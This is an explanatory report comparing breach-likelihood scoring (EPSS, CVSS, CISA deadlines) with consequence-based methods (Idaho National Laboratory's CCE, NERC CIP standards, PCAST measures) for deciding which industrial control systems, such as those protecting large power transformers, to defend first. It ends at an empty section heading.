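# Prioritizing AI Cyber Defense by Physical Recovery Time Instead of Breach Likelihood

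## The question, and what recovery time means

Operators of power grids, pipelines, water works and factories use computers to run their equipment. A utility's security team has to defend those computers with a fixed staff, a fixed budget for AI tools that search software for flaws or monitor networks for intruders, and few maintenance windows, the planned shutdowns when engineers can make changes. The team knows of more flaws than it can address, so someone has to decide which systems come first.

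Security teams often prioritize defenses by breach likelihood, the estimated chance that an intruder will get into a system, or exploit a given flaw, within a stated period. They could instead prioritize by physical recovery time, which is how long recovery takes when it depends on hardware. They would then first protect whatever takes longest to repair or replace, even where a break-in is unlikely.

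Organizations leave many software flaws unfixed even after attackers have exploited them, which shows the shortage behind this choice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of these flaws, which everybody ought to fix. According to *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, CyberScoop's account of the annual breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, more than 13,000 organizations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in the catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

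AI has since made the list longer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes how the company and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That count understates their progress, because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication had barely begun and some patches go out without an announcement. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

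Few AI-discovered flaws have led to an attack so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) put the share at about 1% in July. Ranking flaws by likelihood is appealing in large part because a team that could identify that 1% in advance could skip most of the work.

### The equipment at stake

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. An industrial control system (ICS) is a set of linked controllers, sensors and operator screens that runs a plant or a grid. In its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats ICS as one kind of OT, like building automation and transportation systems.

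OT is harder to fix than office computing. An office can usually tolerate a reboot, but NIST notes that a plant may not, and that its operators must schedule outages days or weeks ahead. NIST puts the life of an office computer component at three to five years and an OT component at 10 to 15. Some OT systems last more than 20 years, by which time the vendor may have stopped issuing patches. *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Prioritization* (2023), an Atlantic Council policy brief by Danielle Jablanski, describes OT devices that run around the clock and rarely have a maintenance window for updates. Lee's *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that many OT systems are certified to run only with a defined set of software, so operators may not be allowed to install even an available patch.

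Lee advises letting only a few authorized devices connect to such systems and putting a firewall in front of them to filter out known attacks. He writes for Cisco, which sells firewalls, but NIST recommends much the same for old equipment. These measures also take staff and money, so a team that cannot patch still has to decide which systems to protect first.

The large power transformer (LPT) is the standard example of hardware that is slow to replace. Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances with little loss, then lower it near the customers. An LPT is rated at 100 megavolt-amperes or more, and manufacturers usually build it to order. *Electricity Grid* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes LPTs as expensive, slow to replace, and vulnerable to wear, natural disasters, and cyber and physical attacks.

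A transformer is mostly metal, insulation and oil, so a cyber attack would threaten it through the OT around it. NIST lists interference with equipment protection systems as a possible result of an OT incident, one that "could endanger costly and difficult-to-replace equipment." Defending a transformer against a cyber attack therefore means defending the devices that control and protect it.

### Service restoration and equipment replacement

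"Recovery time" can mean service restoration time, which is how long customers go without power, heat, fuel or another service, or equipment replacement time, which is how long the owner needs to repair or replace damaged hardware. Either can be long while the other is short.

In 2021, Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel supplier, lost service without any broken equipment. CSIS's *Threats Happen; Consequences Don’t Have to* recounts that ransomware (malicious software that holds data or computers hostage for payment) struck the company's billing department but not its OT. The company shut down its OT anyway because it did not know how far the malware had spread, and the pipeline stopped. Service restoration time was six days, and equipment replacement time was zero. A defender who had ranked Colonial's systems by equipment replacement time would have put billing near the bottom.

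In the reverse case, a large transformer fails at a substation whose other transformers have spare capacity. Operators reroute the power and restore service within hours, but replacing the transformer may take years. Until then, the grid has less spare capacity, and a second failure at the same substation could cause a long blackout. Equipment replacement time therefore measures how long the grid stays fragile, and only sometimes how long customers are without power.

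Recovery time, even when measured correctly, is not enough to determine how bad a loss is. The National Academies' *Recoverability as a First-Class Security Objective* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that a month's shutdown may be acceptable in some settings but could be catastrophic in elections, stock markets or war. Consequence, the harm that follows if a system is lost or misused, includes deaths, pollution and cost as well as duration.

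### Likelihood times consequence

Security specialists usually combine the two considerations in a single formula:

risk = likelihood × consequence

NIST's online glossary lists more than twenty definitions of *risk*. In the most common one, risk is "typically a function of" an event's adverse impacts and its likelihood, which doesn't require multiplying the two. Multiplication is the simplest choice, though, and when the inputs are real numbers, the product is the expected loss, which is the average loss per year over a very long run of years.

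The choice of ranking measure can change which system comes first, as this example with invented figures shows. An office system has a 20% chance each year of an outage that lasts 2 days, so its expected loss is 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 days a year. A machine has a 0.1% chance each year of damage that takes 900 days to repair, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 900 = 0.9 days a year. The office system ranks first by likelihood, by a factor of 200, but the machine ranks first by expected loss, by a factor of more than two.

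If the machine's yearly chance falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, its expected loss drops to 0.09 days and the office system ranks first again. The two expected losses are equal when the machine's yearly chance is about 0.044% (0.4 ÷ 900), or one in 2,250.

This makes the formula hard to use for rare events. To rank these two systems correctly, a defender has to know whether the machine's probability is above or below one in 2,250, and would normally estimate that from a long record of comparable attacks. The Atlantic Council brief points out that OT has fewer known and analyzed incidents than ordinary computing, and that attacks with physical effects are less repeatable. An estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

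The calculation also depends on which of the two kinds of recovery time is used, and the 900 days are equipment replacement time. If customers of the invented machine would have their service back in 2 days, its expected service loss at the 0.1% chance is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 days a year, and the office system again leads by a factor of 200. Whether the machine should come first then depends on how much those 900 days of reduced slack matter, which the formula doesn't include unless someone adds a value for it.

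### Three versions of the proposal

"Rank by recovery time" could mean that recovery time replaces likelihood, that it multiplies likelihood, or that it only breaks ties between systems that are about equally likely to suffer a breach. Applied to the two invented systems, these rules give different answers:

| Role of recovery time | First in line if the machine's yearly chance is 0.1% | First in line if it is 0.01% |
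| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaces likelihood | Machine | Machine |
| Multiplies likelihood | Machine | Office system |
| Breaks ties | Office system | Office system |

No published source appears to propose the first version, replacement, for AI defense, though several propose something close in other settings. Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a method from Idaho National Laboratory, assumes that an intruder already has access and ranks events by their consequences, of which recovery time is only a part. The Atlantic Council brief also ranks by effects. Its users write six scenarios for a site, score each for severity from 10 to 50, and multiply the score by a weight for how likely the scenario is to cause public panic or overwhelm local responders. In a trial on an imaginary prison, a takeover of the cell doors had the highest severity score, 50, while a communications failure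 that also threatened the control systems scored 40. The communications failure ranked higher after participants weighted for strain on responders (40 × 0.25 = 10, against 50 × 0.15 = 7.5). The score does not include recovery time. The brief says adequate analysis of mean time to recover from cyber impacts "does not exist at scale," so a government that wanted to rank a whole sector by recovery time would first have to collect the numbers.

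In *Focus on Recovery and Resilience in 2021*, Peterson, an ICS security specialist, argues that it would be "foolhardy" for owners to put significantly more resources into reducing likelihood. He writes that for two decades cyber attacks have done very little harm to control systems compared with weather, supply problems and ordinary breakdowns, so owners should expect some attacks to succeed and prepare to recover. This is the most direct case for recovery among these works, but it doesn't quite support replacing breach likelihood with recovery time as the basis for setting priorities. Peterson's premise is itself an estimate of likelihood, which he says could change at any time because it reflects a lack of effort by attackers. He also compares spending on prevention with spending on recovery, which leaves open which system a defender should protect first.

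Some people who favor consequence-based methods would not want them used alone. Sarah Freeman, an engineer at the research organization MITRE, says in Industrial Cyber's *Choosing Consequence-Based Cyber Risk Management* that these strategies should fit with the risk management an organization already has.

Multiplication has the most official backing, since NIST's guide pairs the impact of an event with its likelihood. The guide's example table sorts outages at multiple sites into three levels: low impact if full restoration takes less than an hour, moderate if it takes more than an hour, and high if it takes "one or more days." A 2-day outage and a 900-day outage are therefore both rated high. If the two invented systems both caused outages of this kind, that row would rate them the same, likelihood would decide between them, and the office system would come first, just as it would if the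 defender had ignored recovery time. NIST does invite organizations to adjust the levels, and the table has other rows, including cost and injuries, that might separate the two systems. But multiplication can only reflect a very long recovery if the impact scale distinguishes it from a shorter one.

Tie-breaking seems to have no published advocate. It is the most modest of the three and would leave existing rankings mostly intact, but it might affect more decisions than its name suggests, because likelihood scales are often coarse. NIST suggests five levels, from very low to very high, so a utility with hundreds of systems would have many on the same level. The CISA catalog also produces ties. According to Verizon, the median organization had 16 flaws from the catalog to patch in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier. Attackers had already exploited all of them somewhere, so being in the catalog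 doesn't help a team decide which to patch first, but the time needed to replace the equipment behind each flaw might.

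## How defenders rank systems by the likelihood of a breach

Researchers and vendors publish each known flaw under a CVE identifier, a standard serial number. To decide what to repair first, a security team matches these flaws against an inventory of the products it runs, sorts the matches by some score, and works down the list until staff or maintenance time runs out. *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, guidance from CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends counting each pairing of a patch with an installed product as a separate job, because the same flaw can matter much more in one place than in another.

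The choice of score can decide whether a flaw gets fixed. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the example of a security officer facing a flaw that engineers could not easily work around. Its severity score of 7.4 out of 10 might, on its own, make the officer hesitate to leave it unfixed. But a second score puts the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at 1%, so the officer accepts the risk and records the reason.

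### Severity scores

The 7.4 in that example comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the system. Its base score reflects fixed properties of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can use it over a network and how much control it gives. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a program can score near 10 even if nobody attacks it. Users can adjust the score for current threats and for their own environment. If they don't, the score uses the worst case for both by default, according to FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

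CVSS scores have one decimal place, so there are only 101 possible values and many ties. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, studied about 38,000 flaws published between March and December 2025 and found 3,743 of them tied at 9.8. A team with time for 5% of the flaws would have selected 1,919, using a tie-breaking rule to choose 1,678 of them.

Breaking ties by recovery time could have determined up to 87% of that list, at least where the tied flaws affected different equipment. It would change almost nothing with a finer score such as EPSS, for which Martinuz and Ceravolo found between 1 and 19 flaws tied at the cutoff.

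### What EPSS predicts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers start with a record of which flaws attackers have tried to exploit, and when. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists the record's sources as sensors, intrusion-detection systems and honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attacks. For version 4, released in March 2025, the developers had evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws a month, according to *Introducing EPSS v4*, an announcement from Empirical Security, which builds the model.

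The developers then describe each flaw by features that don't depend on anyone having seen an attack. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists the vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and any public exploit code. Version 3 had around 1,500 variables. A machine-learning method called XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, finds which patterns of features were associated with past exploitation.

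Every day, the trained model uses the current features of each published flaw to give it a score between 0 and 1. If the model is well calibrated, then within 30 days attackers will try to exploit about five in every hundred flaws with a score of 0.05. FIRST also publishes a percentile for each flaw, which is the share of all flaws with the same score or a lower one. Because most flaws have low scores, a flaw with a small probability can still have a high percentile.

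Recent attacks on a flaw do not raise its score. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written when version 3 was current, gives two reasons. Some attack records come from companies that sell them, and a score that moved with each attack would reveal that data. A model that used past sightings would also assign very low scores to flaws with no recorded attacks, even though sensors can miss attacks. FIRST therefore advises defenders to let direct evidence of exploitation override the score.

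The score covers attempts anywhere in the world, whether or not they succeed. It leaves out a site's own defenses and the harm from a successful attack, and FIRST warns against treating it as a complete picture of risk.

To rank systems rather than individual flaws, defenders can combine the scores for all the flaws on each machine. If a machine has ten flaws that each score 0.05, and attacks on them are independent, the chance that attackers will try at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance that an intruder will get into this particular machine could be far lower, because the scores cover attempts anywhere in the world.

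### How accurate the predictions are

EPSS produces dated forecasts, so anyone can check them against later events. Its developers use three measures. *Effort* is the share of all flaws that a rule selects for repair, *coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that it selects, and *efficiency* is the share of selected flaws that attackers did exploit. Empirical Security compared version 4 with the simple rule of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more:

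| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix every flaw with CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Fix the top flaws by EPSS | 6% | roughly the same | 47% |

Out of about 239,000 flaws, that is roughly 121,000 repairs under the CVSS rule and 14,000 under EPSS, for much the same protection.

The current version of EPSS, version 5, went live on June 15, 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on a scale where a random order would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1.0. Version 5 scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data.

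These figures come from the developer, and an outside test of version 4 produced less favorable results. Martinuz and Ceravolo, of the University of Milan, reconstructed the scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication. They took the top 5% by EPSS and the top 5% by CVSS, then counted how many flaws on each list CISA added to its catalog of known exploited flaws in the next 180 days. CISA added 40 of the flaws published between March and December 2025. The EPSS list contained 16 of them and the CVSS list 5, while a random list would have contained about 2. The most favorable way of breaking ties in CVSS scores would have raised that list's count only to 9.

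CISA added 11 of the flaws published in the first quarter of 2026 to its catalog of exploited flaws. The CVSS list contained 4 of them and the EPSS list 3, but a different tie-breaking rule could have reversed that order. With so few cases, this result is weak evidence of which score is better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later added were on neither list (21 of 40 in the first period and 6 of 11 in the second).

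Only 0.83% of the flaws on the 2025 EPSS list later entered CISA's catalog, far below the 47% efficiency reported by its developer, Empirical Security, but the two figures measure different things. Empirical Security counted any recorded exploitation, of old or new flaws. Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only recently published flaws that later entered the much shorter catalog, and excluded those CISA had already listed.

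I would guess that most office security teams should be happy with a list eight times better than chance.

A utility that could lose a transformer for years has more reason to worry about the 24 flaws, out of 40, that the EPSS list missed.

Likelihood scores are also free, they cover every published flaw, and a computer can sort thousands of them in seconds. They change quickly when new information appears. One flaw published in December 2025 had an EPSS score of 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after 30 days, and CISA added it to its catalog of exploited flaws the following March. Perhaps most important, outsiders can check how often the scores are wrong, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did with archived data. Rankings based on the consequences of very rare events have no comparable record of correct and incorrect predictions.

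### The known-exploited list and its deadlines

CISA adds a flaw to its catalog when it has evidence of active exploitation, not when it forecasts exploitation. It added three flaws in one July notice (CISA, 2026). An entry is therefore strong evidence of danger, but it can come late, and attackers may be exploiting flaws that aren't in the catalog.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (June 2026) set new repair deadlines for federal civilian agencies. The deadline depends on four things: whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether the machine is reachable from public networks, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CISA publishes three of the answers for every flaw, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are reachable from public networks.

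The deadlines are 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next scheduled major upgrade. Under the full table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, any flaw that is outside the catalog, on an unexposed machine, and hard to exploit automatically can wait for the upgrade, even if it gives an attacker total control. A flaw in a controller that protects a large transformer could easily fit that description, and because OT stays in service so long, the next major upgrade may be a long way off. If CISA later added the flaw to the catalog, the deadline would become 14 days.

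CISA wrote the directive for federal information systems. It also "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to adopt the same actions, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

### Adding effects on mission and safety

The CISA deadlines are one version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from Carnegie Mellon and CISA that uses decision trees instead of numerical scores. CERT/CC's example tree for organizations that install patches goes further than the deadlines, because it includes the effects of an attack on people and on the organization's mission. It has four inputs:

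- **Exploitation:** none known, a public demonstration, or active attacks
- **Exposure:** small, controlled or open
- **Automation:** whether attackers can reliably automate the attack
- **Human impact:** low, medium, high or very high, based on safety and mission effects together

The 72 combinations lead to four outcomes: defer the patch, install it at scheduled maintenance, install it sooner than usual ("out-of-cycle"), or act immediately.

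The transformer controller has small exposure, no known exploitation and a flaw that is hard to exploit automatically. Defenders would therefore defer the patch if human impact is low or medium, and apply it at scheduled maintenance if impact is high or very high. If attackers begin exploiting the flaw, those outcomes become scheduled and out-of-cycle patching, respectively. With or without active exploitation, the higher impact levels raise the patch's priority by one step. Impact alone cannot make the patch immediate, because only 3 of the 72 combinations call for immediate action, and all 3 require active exploitation and open exposure.

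Somebody has to judge these impacts for each system. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) notes that this manual work makes SSVC hard for organizations with thousands of flaws to use. CERT/CC suggests default values for teams that lack information, but a default gives a critical controller the same rating as a minor one.

None of these methods has a field for the length of recovery, though two of them come close:

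| Method | What it includes about recovery |
| --- | --- |
| EPSS | Nothing |
| CVSS version 4.0 | An optional label, which does not change the score |
| CISA's 2026 deadlines | Nothing |
| SSVC tree for installing patches | Wording within the impact levels, with no durations |

The CVSS recovery label has three main values, according to the security vendor Rapid7 (2023): "automatic" if a system recovers by itself, "user" if somebody needs to step in, and "irrecoverable" if the system can't recover. A two-day manual repair and a two-year one could both be "user." FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* places the label among the supplemental metrics, which don't change the final score.

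SSVC's mission scale, described in CERT/CC's *Mission Impact*, has a level for an essential function that fails for longer than is acceptable, which roughly measures service restoration time. The safety scale comes closer to measuring equipment damage. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* rates an event as critical if parts of the physical system break but the system can still recover its lost functions, and as catastrophic if the whole system is lost. A ruined transformer at a substation with spare capacity would probably be rated critical, whether replacing it took three weeks or three years.

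An older proposal was to build physical effects into CVSS itself. Idaho National Laboratory's *Concept for Cyber-Physical Consequence Process* (2015), written for the Department of Homeland Security, adjusts the score according to the industrial component that has the flaw, the access an attacker would gain, and the physical impact on the power system. When the laboratory tried the method on three flaws with high base scores, their final ratings were medium or low.

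That result supports the idea that severe software flaws need not have severe physical effects, but it rests on only three cases. The laboratory also says that the final ratings depended heavily on how widely operators use the affected component. A rare component can therefore receive a low rating even if losing it would be very serious for the site that has it, which is a problem for anyone trying to protect unusual equipment that is slow to replace.

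### Where likelihood scores weaken in OT

EPSS depends on recorded attacks, and OT has few of them. The model can still score an industrial flaw from its vendor, description and other features, but it probably learned most of its patterns from ordinary computer systems. The accuracy figures above do not separate industrial flaws from the rest, so it is unclear whether the scores are less accurate for OT, or by how much.

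The 30-day forecast is also too short for equipment that operators can rarely shut down. An operator whose next maintenance window is a year away needs to know the chance of exploitation during that year. If a flaw's score stayed at 1% and each 30-day period were independent, the chance over twelve periods would be about 11%. But the score could change within weeks, as it did for the December 2025 flaw. The time span of the first version of EPSS would have suited this operator better, since Cyentia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* describes that version as estimating the chance of exploitation within a year of disclosure.

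Defenders can have very little time to fix a flaw. *Electric Grid Cybersecurity*, a 2026 summary from Dragos, which sells operational technology (OT) security products and services, puts the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit at 24 days in 2025. It also reports that attackers were already exploiting about 4% of that year's industrial flaws when the flaws became public.

That 4% is the closest recent figure to the share of industrial flaws that need immediate action, but it doesn't measure that share directly, because urgency also depends on the device affected. At a given plant, an isolated device may have a flaw that attackers are exploiting elsewhere, while a fix is more urgent for an exposed, important device whose flaw nobody has exploited. Dragos recommends considering whether a device is reachable from the internet and how much it matters to operations, which already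 combines likelihood with consequence.

All these methods have the most trouble with intrusions that involve no software flaw. When an intruder logs in with a stolen password, there is no CVE to score. Dragos reports that intruders are gaining access through the remote connections that operators and vendors use, and that the intruders' commands can look like normal engineering work. A utility that patched every flaw in EPSS order would still have to decide which of those connections, and which of the workstations behind them, to guard first.

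## How engineers rank systems by the consequences of losing them

One way to choose among those connections and workstations is to assume that an intruder has already got past all of them, then work out which loss would do the most harm. CCE, Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven method, begins this way. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes how a team of engineers and security specialists lists the worst events that could befall an organization and scores them. The team finishes this ranking before the three later phases, which cover how an attack might unfold and how to prevent it.

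### Listing the events

The team assumes that the intruder understands the equipment and has full access (including every password), the necessary tools, and the necessary engineering help. The team doesn't estimate how likely this is. It makes the same assumption for every event, so likelihood doesn't affect the ranking.

The team next agrees on what counts as serious harm. Freeman and colleagues give the example of an outage on the transmission system that costs more than $1 million to repair or recover from. An organization could use the length of the outage instead. Members then list events that would cross that line, drawing on past accidents, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as attacks, and remove any that nobody could cause through a computer. This yes-or-no judgment is the only step that involves anything like likelihood. A one-in-a-million event stays on the list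 if an intruder could cause it at all.

### Scoring them

Each event gets a score of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each of six criteria, where 0 means the effect is inconsequential. Specialists from the electricity sector wrote the example thresholds below, which are condensed here. "Demand" means demand the utility has committed to serve.

| Criterion | Weight | Low (1) | Medium (3) | High (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
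| Area | 3 | Up to 300 MW of demand unserved | 301 to 1,500 MW | More than 1,500 MW |
| Duration | 3 | Service back within a day, or supply lost for under a week | 1 to 5 days, or a week to a month | 5 days or more, or over a month |
| Breadth of attack | 3 | Recovery possible with resources at hand | Recovery needs extra time or staff | Many parts hit, recovery time unknown |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | Owner can restore it and trusts the result | Owner lacks the resources to restore confidence | Owner can restore it but doesn't trust the result |
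| Safety | 2 | Risk on site only | Risk beyond the fence | Possible loss of life |
| Cost | 1 | Significant but affordable | Takes years to recover financially | Possible bankruptcy |

The team multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

points = 3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × confidence + 2 × safety + 1 × cost

The weights add up to 14, so the maximum is 14 × 5 = 70 points. The final severity score is the event's points as a percentage of 70. Freeman and colleagues expect organizations to change the criteria, thresholds and weights to fit their own needs. For instance, a company that cares most about safety might raise the safety weight from 2 to 3.

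Their worked example is an accident. During the commissioning of a power plant, an interruption in the power supply knocked out the control system, and the plant's steam turbine suffered extensive damage. Repairs cost $12 million and the owner lost another $30 million in income. The team scored it as follows:

| Criterion | Score × weight | Points | Team's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area | 1 × 3 | 3 | The utility could serve customers by other means |
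| Duration | 5 × 3 | 15 | Recovery probably took more than a month |
| Breadth | 3 × 3 | 9 | Several systems, and other plants, could be affected |
| Confidence | 3 × 2 | 6 | Managers would have to treat the system as compromised until an investigation |
| Safety | 1 × 2 | 2 | Possible risk to staff on site |
| Cost | 3 × 1 | 3 | Years to recover financially |
| **Total** | | **38** | 38 of 70, or 54% |

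### How much recovery time counts in CCE

Recovery time is an input to CCE, and in this example it is the largest one. Duration supplies 15 of the 38 points.

The 15 points come from equipment, since the utility could still serve its customers. The duration criterion can measure either how long customers are without service or how long the grid is without the lost supply, and the team used the second. If it had used only the first, which was presumably zero, the turbine would have scored 23 of 70, or 33%.

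This works for a turbine because a broken generator counts as lost supply. It works less well for a transformer at a substation with spare capacity. Customers there keep their power and the grid loses no generation, so a team that followed the example thresholds literally could score duration as 0, even if replacing the transformer took three years.

The scale's top band also starts at 5 days without service or one month of lost supply, so a six-week loss of supply and a three-year loss both get 15 points, even though extending a blackout from four days to five adds 6 points. The three-year loss would probably cost more, but cost has a weight of 1, so even a jump from low to high on that criterion adds only 4 points.

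CCE still separates long recoveries from short ones better than NIST's example table, which puts a 2-day outage and a 900-day outage in the same band. Under CCE's thresholds, 2 days without service scores 3 and 900 days of lost supply scores 5. These scores preserve the order but shrink a ratio of 450 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. An organization that worries about multi-year losses could add a higher band, since the thresholds are only examples. Freeman and colleagues advise teams to redefine the criteria if too many events get similar scores.

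Other parts of the score also reflect recovery but don't measure how long it takes. Breadth depends on whether the owner has the resources to recover, confidence depends on whether the owner can trust the restored system, and cost includes restoration. Together with duration, these criteria account for 45 of the 70 possible points. An event that is hard to recover from therefore tends to rank high in CCE, even when its duration exceeds the top of the duration scale.

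A harder problem is that the team may not know how long recovery would take. CCE lets it drop a criterion it can't score and calculate the percentage from the remaining points. Freeman and colleagues show that the turbine's score hardly changes without breadth (29 of 55, or 53%), confidence (32 of 60, or 53%) or cost (35 of 65, or 54%). They warn that dropping criteria makes a score less valid, but they don't test the example without duration. That would give 23 of 55, or 42%. A team that pursued only events above 50% would keep the turbine in the first three cases but drop it in the fourth because nobody knew the repair time.

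### Comparing sites across a sector

Missing repair times are a bigger obstacle for a government that wants to compare hundreds of sites. The Atlantic Council brief avoids the problem with a score that doesn't use recovery time. Users rate the severity of each scenario using 21 questions, such as how new the threat is, how many OT systems it affects and how widely the press has covered it.

Recovery affects which scenarios are chosen. In all six, an intruder must manipulate what operators see or control, which the brief defines as a loss that operators cannot reverse automatically or remotely. Every scenario therefore requires some hands-on recovery, but whether that takes an hour or a year does not directly affect the score.

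The brief also combines a site's six scenarios into one number, so an official could compare a prison with a water utility, or pick the top 10% of sites in a sector for extra protection. For the imaginary prison, the severity scores add up to 210 unweighted, 38 when weighted for public panic, and 36 when weighted for strain on responders. The prison's priority score is 38 × 36 ÷ 210, or about 6.5.

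The weights make this comparison weaker than it looks. Users assign them by rank within each site, so every site has two scenarios with the top weight for panic, even if no scenario there would alarm the public much. Differences between sites come mostly from the severity ratings, which are the users' own judgments. The method seems better suited to its other purpose, choosing which scenario a single site should rehearse.

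A year later, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed that organizations start measuring recovery. Its *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024) lists ten candidate measures of how well an organization could cope with a future failure. The first, "hard-restart recovery time," is the time needed to rebuild a system from scratch. The second covers how far failures spread and could include the median tested recovery time across all of a system's single points of failure. Organizations would report their results voluntarily, and the public would learn which ones had reported and how each sector was doing overall.

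The council's measures use recovery time, but mostly the time it takes to restore service. The hard-restart measure largely covers whether backups survive and whether staff can get software and data running again. Equipment replacement is included more indirectly, through a recommendation that organizations test whether their stockpiles are adequate.

PCAST also wants each sector to set limits on the harm from any failure, such as no more than 50,000 people without electricity for more than 7 days. Such a limit is easy to understand and check. It has the same weakness as CCE's top band, because a sector that leaves more than 50,000 people without power misses the goal equally whether the outage lasts 8 days or a year.

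The council's most direct argument for recovery concerns availability, the share of time that a system is working. The usual formula is:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

A system that runs for 990 days between failures and takes 10 days to repair is available 99% of the time. Doubling the time between failures raises availability to about 99.5%, and so does halving the repair time. PCAST argues that in many complex, widely distributed systems, faster repair is the better way to raise availability.

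That is a good argument for investing in faster repair, but it doesn't imply that defenders should first protect whatever takes longest to repair. Availability depends on how often a system fails as well as how long it stays down, so it resembles the version of the proposal that multiplies likelihood by recovery time. On priorities, the council recommends a national list of the most important organizations, based on the critical functions they support. It doesn't mention recovery time as a reason to list an organization.

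### Grid rules that sort by impact

North American power companies already have to rank their computer systems by the consequences of losing them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) puts the number of US organizations subject to mandatory standards at about 1,673.

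NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the newest version of the CIP-002 standard, determines how much protection each computer system needs. Owners classify a system as high, medium or low impact according to the facility it serves. The high level covers major control centers, including those that balance 3,000 MW or more of generation. The medium level includes systems that could quickly disrupt 1,500 MW or more at a single power plant and those serving transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts (kV) or above. Most other systems on the high-voltage grid are low impact. FERC (2026) notes that most grid cyber systems are in this level and therefore face fewer security requirements.

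NERC (2024) calls these "bright-line" criteria because they rely on fixed thresholds. Under the rule for mid-voltage substations, a substation gets 700 points for each line between 200 and 299 kV and 1,300 for each line between 300 and 499 kV. Its systems are medium impact if the total exceeds 3,000 and the substation connects to at least three others. For example, a substation with three 345 kV lines to three neighbors would have 3,900 points, so its systems would be medium impact. With four 230 kV lines instead, it would have 2,800 points, and its systems would be low impact unless another criterion applied.

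The points depend on neither recovery time nor breach likelihood. Two substations with identical lines get the same points even if one has a spare transformer on site and the other would wait years for a replacement. High-voltage substations often have large transformers, so the rule may incidentally give extra protection to some equipment that is slow to replace.

The only short time limit in the criteria concerns how soon harm begins, and the criteria have no equivalent for how long it lasts. For large power plants, and for equipment that supports grid voltage, a shared computer system counts as medium impact only if it could harm reliable operation within 15 minutes.

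This is unlikely to change soon. FERC approved CIP-002-8 in March 2026, and the main revision concerns control centers run by transmission companies. These centers become medium impact above 6,000 points on a similar scale. FERC reports that NERC chose this threshold after a field test using simulated power flows. The new version can't take effect before its predecessor, CIP-002-7, which is part of a group of standards that start on April 1, 2028, according to the Troutman Energy Report, an energy law site.

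A separate standard, CIP-014, covers physical attacks on substations. Transmission owners must identify substations whose loss could destabilize the grid, split it into uncontrolled pieces or start cascading failures. FERC (2026) approved a new version, CIP-014-4, in September, after NERC found that owners were assessing their substations inconsistently, sometimes without adequate technical studies. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, explains that owners must now document their method and simulate both the grid's immediate reaction to a loss and the state in which it settles. They must also consider attacks that affect facilities close to one another.

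CIP-014 addresses what happens to the grid right after a loss, and its stated purpose does not mention repair time. NERC's June 2025 draft, *CIP-014-4* (2025), required owners to set thresholds for at least unacceptable loss of demand and loss of generation. Both thresholds are amounts of power, with no duration. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2025), written for the same draft, left the choice of measures to the owner, so a company might have been able to consider repair time.

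Leaving recovery time out of both standards makes some sense. Their purpose is to keep the whole grid running, and a cascading failure can black out a region whether or not it damages any equipment. An auditor can also check a substation's voltage or line count more easily than a company's estimate of replacement time. But a utility that used only these ratings to decide which systems AI tools should examine first would miss differences in replacement time within each level, including the low level, where most of its systems are likely to be.

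### Criticism of CCE, and results from its use

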